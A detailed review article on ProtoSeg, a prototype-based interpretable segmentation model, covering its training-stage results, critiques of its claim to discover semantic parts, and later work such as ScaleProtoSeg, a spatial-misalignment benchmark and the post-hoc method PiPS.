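The rise in mIoU is the more surprising result, because the diversity loss does not reward correct labels. Penalties of this kind usually lower accuracy, but this one raised mIoU by 2.5 points on Pascal and 5.6 on Cityscapes. This is probably because ten near-identical prototypes act as a single typical vector for a class, so the backbone has to make a car's windows, wheels and bodywork all resemble that vector. With distinct prototypes, each part only has to be close to one of them. The larger gain on Cityscapes fits this explanation, since the prototypes overlapped more there to begin with.

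ProtoSeg needs the diversity loss for accuracy as well as interpretability. Without it, ProtoSeg would trail DeepLabv2 by almost ten points on Cityscapes.

### Accuracy at each stage of training

Sacha and colleagues also measured the model after each of the main training stages.

| Stage | Pascal prototypes | Pascal mIoU | Cityscapes prototypes | Cityscapes mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 210 | 25.65 | 190 | 31.45 |
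| Joint training | 210 | 68.24 | 190 | 65.38 |
| Projection | 201 | 72.00 | 188 | 67.24 |
| Pruning | 133 | 72.05 | 128 | 67.23 |

ResNet-101 is frozen during the warm-up, and the low scores at that point mean that prototypes are of little use on top of features learned for classifying whole images. Most of the accuracy comes from joint training, when the backbone's vectors can change so that their distance to a prototype helps predict the class.

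After projection, mIoU rose by 3.8 points on Pascal and 1.9 on Cityscapes, although replacing values tuned in training could easily have reduced accuracy a little. Perhaps the tuned prototypes lay slightly outside the region where real patch vectors lie. The similarity score is steepest at very small distances, so moving a prototype onto a real patch could make it respond much more strongly to similar patches.

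Pruning then removed about a third of the prototypes with practically no effect on mIoU. This leaves the user fewer patches to look through. It also suggests that the removed prototypes had little influence on the labels. A class's score is close to a plain sum over its prototypes, so removing influential ones should have put that class at a disadvantage.

### A second backbone

Sacha and colleagues put the prototype layer on a U-Net to check that the method doesn't depend on DeepLab. They used 30 labelled microscope images of fruit fly larvae from a 2012 challenge on segmenting neuronal structures, choosing 20 at random for training and keeping 10 for testing. The plain U-Net reached an mIoU of 78.74 with a pixel error of 0.0537, and the version with prototypes reached 76.58 with a pixel error of 0.0540.

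Sacha and colleagues emphasize the nearly equal pixel error, but mIoU fell by 2.2 points. Small classes weigh more in mIoU than in pixel error, so the prototype version probably does worse on the class that covers less of the image. Ten test images from one random split are too few to be confident about a difference of this size. Still, this comparison avoids the mismatch in pretraining and clean-up steps, and its result is close to the corrected estimate for Pascal.

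### Are the prototypes meaningful parts?

The evidence on accuracy is fairly solid, but the evidence for interpretability, the point of the model, consists mostly of pictures. The best show cat prototypes, including one that matches the nose in three different photographs. Repeated matches are what a part detector should produce, and they are less likely to be a coincidence than a single match. But the pictures cover only a few prototypes and a few images, so a reader can't tell how typical they are.

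Even among the published examples, the prototypes for the cat's edge and the person's outline don't correspond to parts. They may well be useful to the model, since it has to label the pixels at the edge of a cat as well as those on its nose. But they make poor explanations, because knowing that a pixel resembles the edge of another cat doesn't help much in judging whether this is a cat.

The abstract goes further and states that ProtoSeg "discovers semantic concepts, in contrast to standard segmentation models". The pictures can't show that standard models fail to do this. A standard network has no prototypes to display, but its feature map might contain vectors for noses and legs just as ProtoSeg's does. Clustering DeepLabv2's vectors and looking at the patches in each cluster would have been a simple check.

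Two kinds of test could have replaced the pictures. The first is a user study, like the one the group had run for ProtoPool. The main ProtoSeg paper has none, and Zieliński's slides from March 2023 list user studies under ProtoPool but not under ProtoSeg. The second is a comparison of the prototypes with human labels for parts. Such labels already existed for Pascal, and the DeepLab team had used a set that divides people into head, torso, upper and lower arms, and upper and lower legs. With these labels, one can count how often a given prototype for person lands on the same body part. Porta and colleagues later ran a test of this kind.

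### What the team left for later

Sacha and colleagues suggest that future work could make ProtoSeg more precise, apply it to newer architectures and harder segmentation tasks, select prototypes better, and share them between classes.

The easiest way to raise the scores was to use a newer architecture. DeepLabv2 was more than six years old when the paper appeared. In experiments by French and colleagues, replacing it with PSPNet, another network built on ResNet-101, raised mIoU on Pascal from 72.59 to 77.59. That gain is larger than the drop the prototypes seem to cause, though the drop might be different on a stronger network.

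ProtoPShare and ProtoPool share prototypes between classes, and Cityscapes has obvious candidates for sharing. For example, ProtoSeg has to learn a separate torso prototype for the person and rider classes. But sharing is harder in segmentation than in classification. If two bird species share a belly prototype, a classifier can still distinguish them by their heads, because it adds up evidence from the whole photograph. In ProtoSeg, a shared torso prototype would support person and rider equally, so another prototype would have to respond at the same spot to distinguish them.

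## What later work did with the open questions, 2024–2026

The first direct successor to ProtoSeg, ScaleProtoSeg, came from another group. Porta and colleagues presented it at WACV in 2025. It learns prototypes at several scales and combines them into small groups. Sacha and colleagues had suggested sharing prototypes between classes. ScaleProtoSeg doesn't do this, but Porta and colleagues did compare its prototypes and ProtoSeg's with human labels for object parts.

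### ScaleProtoSeg

DeepLab adds up the outputs of the four branches in its ASPP module, while ScaleProtoSeg keeps them separate, so each point has four 64-dimensional vectors instead of one. Each class has twelve prototypes, three per branch, and the model compares each prototype only with vectors from its own branch. Prototypes in the branch whose filters sample the most closely spaced points tend to respond in many small spots, while those in the branch with the widest spacing tend to respond in fewer, larger areas.

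Training follows ProtoSeg up to the projection step. The diversity loss is the same but applies within each branch separately, so prototypes from different branches can represent the same part of a car with different amounts of surrounding context.

A grouping stage then replaces pruning. The backbone and prototypes stay frozen while the model learns three groups per class. If $s_m$ is the similarity of a point to prototype $m$, the activation of group $n$ is a weighted geometric mean:

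$$g_n=\prod_m s_m^{\,w_{n,m}},\qquad w_{n,m}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_m w_{n,m}=1$$

If a group weights two prototypes equally and their similarities are 2.40 and 0.41, its activation is about 0.99. If the second similarity drops to 0.01, the activation drops to 0.15, whereas an ordinary average would still be about 1.2. A group therefore responds strongly only where all its main prototypes do. A penalty on the entropy of the weights concentrates each group on a few prototypes, and the model finally sets weights below 0.05 to zero. This leaves an average of 3.4 prototypes per group on Cityscapes and 3.7 on Pascal. For cars, one group responds mostly to the bottom of the car, one to the top and one to the main body.

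Porta and colleagues trained both models three times on Cityscapes, Pascal and ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with 150 classes. These are the average mIoU scores on the validation sets, next to published scores for DeepLabv2:

| Dataset | ProtoSeg | ScaleProtoSeg | DeepLabv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 67.54 | 68.97 | 71.40 |
| Pascal VOC | 71.98 | 71.80 | 77.69 |
| ADE20K | 29.67 | 34.18 | 34.00 |

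The extra scales helped on Cityscapes and ADE20K but not on Pascal. Porta and colleagues think this is because the first two contain many objects at different distances. Some of the gain may also come from describing each point with four times as many numbers. The grouping itself lowers accuracy, by 0.4 to 0.8 points in their best runs.

On ADE20K, ScaleProtoSeg beat the network without prototypes by only 0.18 points, no more than the variation between its own runs. On COCO-Stuff, a larger dataset that uses 171 classes, it scored 34.5 against 39.7 for DeepLabv2. Prototypes still seem to reduce accuracy in general.

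### Do the prototypes match parts?

Porta and colleagues tested the prototypes with two scores adapted from *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022). Both scores use images in which people have marked object parts, such as a bird's head or wing.

Consistency is the percentage of prototypes that match the same object part in different images. For each test image of a prototype's class, Huang and colleagues drew a box around the prototype's strongest response and listed the labeled parts inside it. A prototype counts as consistent if the same part appears in the box in a large enough share of the images.

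**Stability** is the percentage of images in which a prototype stays on exactly the same parts when noise changes the image slightly, averaged over all prototypes.

A street scene can contain many cars, and a single box would miss most of them, so Porta and colleagues instead used all the places where the response was in the top 30%, 20% or 10%, and averaged the results. They also added a third score, **sparsity**, for which lower is better. It counts the prototypes that still influence a class once the smallest last-layer weights are ignored.

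| Dataset | Score | ProtoSeg | ScaleProtoSeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | Consistency | 35.05 | 38.78 |
| Pascal VOC | Stability | 73.45 | 76.30 |
| Pascal VOC | Sparsity | 157.67 | 23.34 |
| Cityscapes | Consistency | 34.48 | 31.11 |
| Cityscapes | Stability | 27.00 | 32.54 |
| Cityscapes | Sparsity | 134 | 12.91 |

ProtoSeg was more consistent on Cityscapes and ScaleProtoSeg on Pascal, but both differences are only about twice the spread between runs, so three runs don't settle which model is better. More importantly, only about a third of the prototypes in either model reliably land on one part, even though the test is fairly lenient. The top 10% of a street photograph can cover an entire pedestrian, so a prototype can get credit for the head, torso and legs at once. The cat's nose in the ProtoSeg paper was probably better than a typical prototype.

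Some of the failures, such as prototypes for edges, may be harmless, and the Cityscapes part labels cover only five classes. Still, the result doesn't support the general claim that ProtoSeg discovers semantic parts.

The sparsity scores exaggerate ScaleProtoSeg's advantage. ProtoSeg's score of 134 is roughly the number of prototypes in the whole model, because it includes the −0.5 weights to other classes, which barely affect the predicted class. ScaleProtoSeg also tunes its last layer for 30,000 updates at a learning rate 25 times higher than ProtoSeg's, with a stronger penalty on most datasets. ProtoSeg might become much sparser with the same tuning.

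### Is the highlighted patch what the model used?

A prototype could match the same part every time and still mislead the user, because the backbone mixes surrounding context into every vector. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured how serious this problem is in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. It appeared at the AAAI conference in 2024, and all five members of the ProtoSeg team were among its authors.

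For each bird photograph, they found the prototype with the strongest response and drew the usual box around its highest activations. They then changed only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, each meant to weaken the response. If the response depended only on the area inside the box, these changes would not affect it.

In an ordinary ProtoPNet, the response fell by an average of 23.7%. The box also moved, its old and new positions overlapping by 76% on average, and classification accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. TesNet's response fell by only 3.4%. The team attributes this robustness mainly to TesNet's similarity function, which, unlike ProtoPNet's, doesn't use the distance between vectors.

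They tried two remedies during training. One covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise, so the model can't rely on any one place being visible. The other runs each image through the network a second time with everything outside the highlighted area masked, and penalizes changes in the activation map. With both remedies, the drop in ProtoPNet's response shrank to 1.7%, and its accuracy after the attack rose to 74.0%.

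Covering rectangles alone produced most of the improvement, reducing the drop in response to 5.0% and raising accuracy on unaltered photographs from 76.4% to 78.6%. It also takes little extra compute, while the second pass lengthens training by about 40%. The remedies helped ProtoPool only slightly, reducing the drop from 11.2% to 8.4%.

These attacks are a worst case, since natural backgrounds aren't designed to suppress a prototype. The benchmark shows that outside pixels can change the response, but not how much they usually contribute.

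Sacha and colleagues tested only image classifiers, on birds and cars, so the size of the problem in ProtoSeg is unknown. There is reason to expect it to be at least as large as in the classifiers, because ProtoSeg uses ProtoPNet's similarity function and ASPP is designed to bring in distant surroundings. In the benchmark, ProtoPNet's response dropped by only 7.0% with the VGG16 backbone, which the team thinks is because VGG16 draws on a smaller area. ScaleProtoSeg's narrowest branch might help a little, but ResNet-101 mixes in much of the context before the branches separate.

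The remedies may also be harder to apply to segmentation. A plain grey patch could be road, wall or car door, and the model may need the surroundings to label it correctly. Training a prototype to ignore the surroundings could make its explanation more accurate but the model's labels worse.

### Doubts about the whole approach

By 2025, Zieliński and his co-authors were critical of prototype models. In *This looks like what?*, they reviewed 53 papers and concluded that the main problem is the number and quality of the prototypes. A match doesn't show the user whether the model responded to colour, shape or texture. Models trained on the same data can also learn different prototypes, and researchers have no agreed way to evaluate the explanations. Tests with domain experts on real tasks are rare because they are expensive.

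They write that these models are "not intrinsically interpretable in practice", because nobody specifies which concepts the models should learn. This is a big concession from a group that had promoted prototypes as the alternative to unreliable post-hoc explanations. Their claim also fits the consistency scores, although the review didn't cover ProtoSeg or ScaleProtoSeg, since WACV was not among its 17 venues.

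The review also covers the problem of redundant prototypes, which ProtoSeg had tackled with its diversity loss. Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, tried to get diversity from the architecture of a bird classifier instead. Their model, DAPL, passes the feature map through ten attention heads. Each head updates every point with its own weighted mixture of information from the whole image. Every species has ten prototypes, and the model compares each one with the output of only one head, so it can't compare all of a species' prototypes with the same vectors.

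Lin and Wright scored prototype diversity from 0 to 1, lowering the score when prototypes overlapped on the same part or were concentrated on a few parts. ProtoPNet scored 0.152 with 76.1% accuracy, and DAPL scored 0.277 with 81.6% accuracy. Adding a penalty on responses to the background raised DAPL's diversity to 0.427.

So the largest gain came from a loss, and DAPL also needs a contrastive loss that pushes the heads' prototypes apart. ProtoSeg's diversity loss already leaves out the background. Separate heads might still be worth trying in segmentation, but they would probably worsen spatial misalignment, since attention can bring information from anywhere in the image to a given point.

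### PiPS: prototypes for a network that already exists

*PiPS* (Adamczyk, Zapala and colleagues, 2026) instead adds prototypes to a finished segmentation network. The team is from the Jagiellonian University, Wrocław University of Science and Technology and IDEAS Research Institute, and doesn't include Zieliński.

The last layer of many segmentation networks scores each class at each point by multiplying the point's features by the class's weights and adding the results. PiPS rotates the features and weights together, which leaves every score unchanged. Suppose a point has the features (3, 4) and the class car has the weights (2, 1), which gives a score of 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. A suitable rotation turns the features into (5, 0) and the weights into (2, −1). The score is still 5 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 10, but it comes from a single feature, which may be easier to explain than a mixture of two.

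In matrix form, with features $X$, class weights $W$ and a rotation $M$:

$$(XM)(WM)^{\top}=XMM^{\top}W^{\top}=XW^{\top}$$

The second step works because a rotation multiplied by its transpose cancels out, so PiPS can use whichever rotation gives the clearest features. It finds this rotation by minimizing the entropy of each feature's activation map, which makes the feature respond in a small, compact area. The training patches where a feature responds most strongly become its prototypes. This takes about an hour on Pascal, while ProtoSeg takes up to two days to train.

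Adamczyk and colleagues report that PiPS reaches an mIoU of 85.70 on Pascal, compared with 71.98 for ProtoSeg. However, PiPS uses DeepLabv3 as its backbone, which scores 85.70 without prototypes, while ProtoSeg uses the older DeepLabv2, which scores 77.69. The difference in backbones therefore accounts for about eight of the roughly fourteen points. Keeping the original accuracy is also unremarkable for a post-hoc method, since Seg-Grad-CAM, which only draws heatmaps, also scores 85.70.

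The explanation can also be wrong even when the prediction is unchanged. To explain a car label, PiPS looks for the features that respond most strongly inside the car's area. As described, this method ignores the class weights, so a feature could respond strongly but have a weight near zero for car. The user would then see a patch that hardly affected the label. This looks fixable, because each feature's exact contribution is its value times its weight.

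The team also asked 26 people without a specific background to rate the explanations from 1 to 5. The average was 3.15 for how similar the prototypes looked to the image, 3.56 for how coherent each set of prototypes was, and 3.60 for whether the feature was present in the image. These ratings are lukewarm, since 3 is the midpoint, and there are no ratings of another method's explanations to compare them with.

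The reported statistics make these ratings look more certain than they are. The team reports that all three averages are significantly above 3, with p = 0.043 for similarity. But with 26 people, the Wilcoxon test they used can't produce a statistic above 351, and they report 3,410.5. They must have counted several ratings from the same person as independent, which tends to make p-values too small, so the average similarity rating may not differ from neutral.

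PiPS works mainly for networks whose last layer is linear. Adapting it to non-linear or query-based decoders, which are common in newer segmentation networks, would be harder.

### Built-in or post-hoc?

The practical case for post-hoc prototypes is strong, because someone who already has an accurate network can explain it without replacing it. There is also some evidence that the prototypes needn't be worse than built-in ones. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) extracted prototypes from ordinary bird classifiers. With most of the backbones tested, these prototypes scored higher on consistency and stability than those of earlier built-in models.

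PiPS's rotation is exact, so the usual objection that post-hoc methods only approximate the model doesn't apply to it. But the training patches that PiPS shows only illustrate a feature, and removing them would change nothing in the network. In ProtoSeg, the label depends on the distance to the displayed patch, so someone auditing a wrong label can see how much that patch contributed.

That guarantee is useful when a mistake is serious enough to investigate. It is less useful if the auditor can't tell what the two patches have in common, and the consistency scores and the benchmark are discouraging on that point. For most uses, the guarantee hardly seems worth losing a few points of mIoU and fully retraining the model. A fair test would compare ProtoSeg and PiPS on the same backbone, measuring their consistency, their stability and how well people spot errors with each.

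### Zieliński's work after ProtoSeg

Some of Zieliński's later research aimed to make prototypes less ambiguous. *LucidPPN* (2024), which he co-wrote, separates colour from the other visual features. If two bird species differ mainly in belly colour, the explanation can show that colour decided the classification. Shape and texture remain mixed, as he and his co-authors acknowledge in their review.

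The review also proposes more personal prototypes, which experts could add, remove or reweight to suit their knowledge. A radiologist, for instance, might delete a prototype that responds to a label on the scan. But people might also delete useful features that look strange, and human feedback sometimes lowered accuracy in earlier experiments.

His other line of work is post-hoc explanation. Researchers at the Jagiellonian University, in cooperation with the Max Planck Institute, developed *DAVE* (2026), an attribution method for vision transformers that shows which parts of an image mattered most for a decision. It uses gradients, like many of the saliency methods that the ProtoSeg paper treated as unreliable. Zieliński and the doctoral student Adam Wróbel explained DAVE in a 2026 Radio Kraków interview, *Co „widzi” chatbot?*. Zieliński was by then director of the university's AI centre.

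In the interview he pointed out that a transformer processes the whole image from the start. This is a problem for prototypes because every vector can depend on distant pixels from the first layer onwards. An attribution method is at least meant to trace that influence back to the image, rather than treating the matching patch as its source.

Zieliński also warned that chatbots can make correct decisions for the wrong reasons, a problem that no accuracy score would reveal. He added that researchers can examine open models from the inside but not closed ones such as ChatGPT. ProtoSeg, PiPS and DAVE can't be applied to closed models either, because all three need access to the network's internal calculations.
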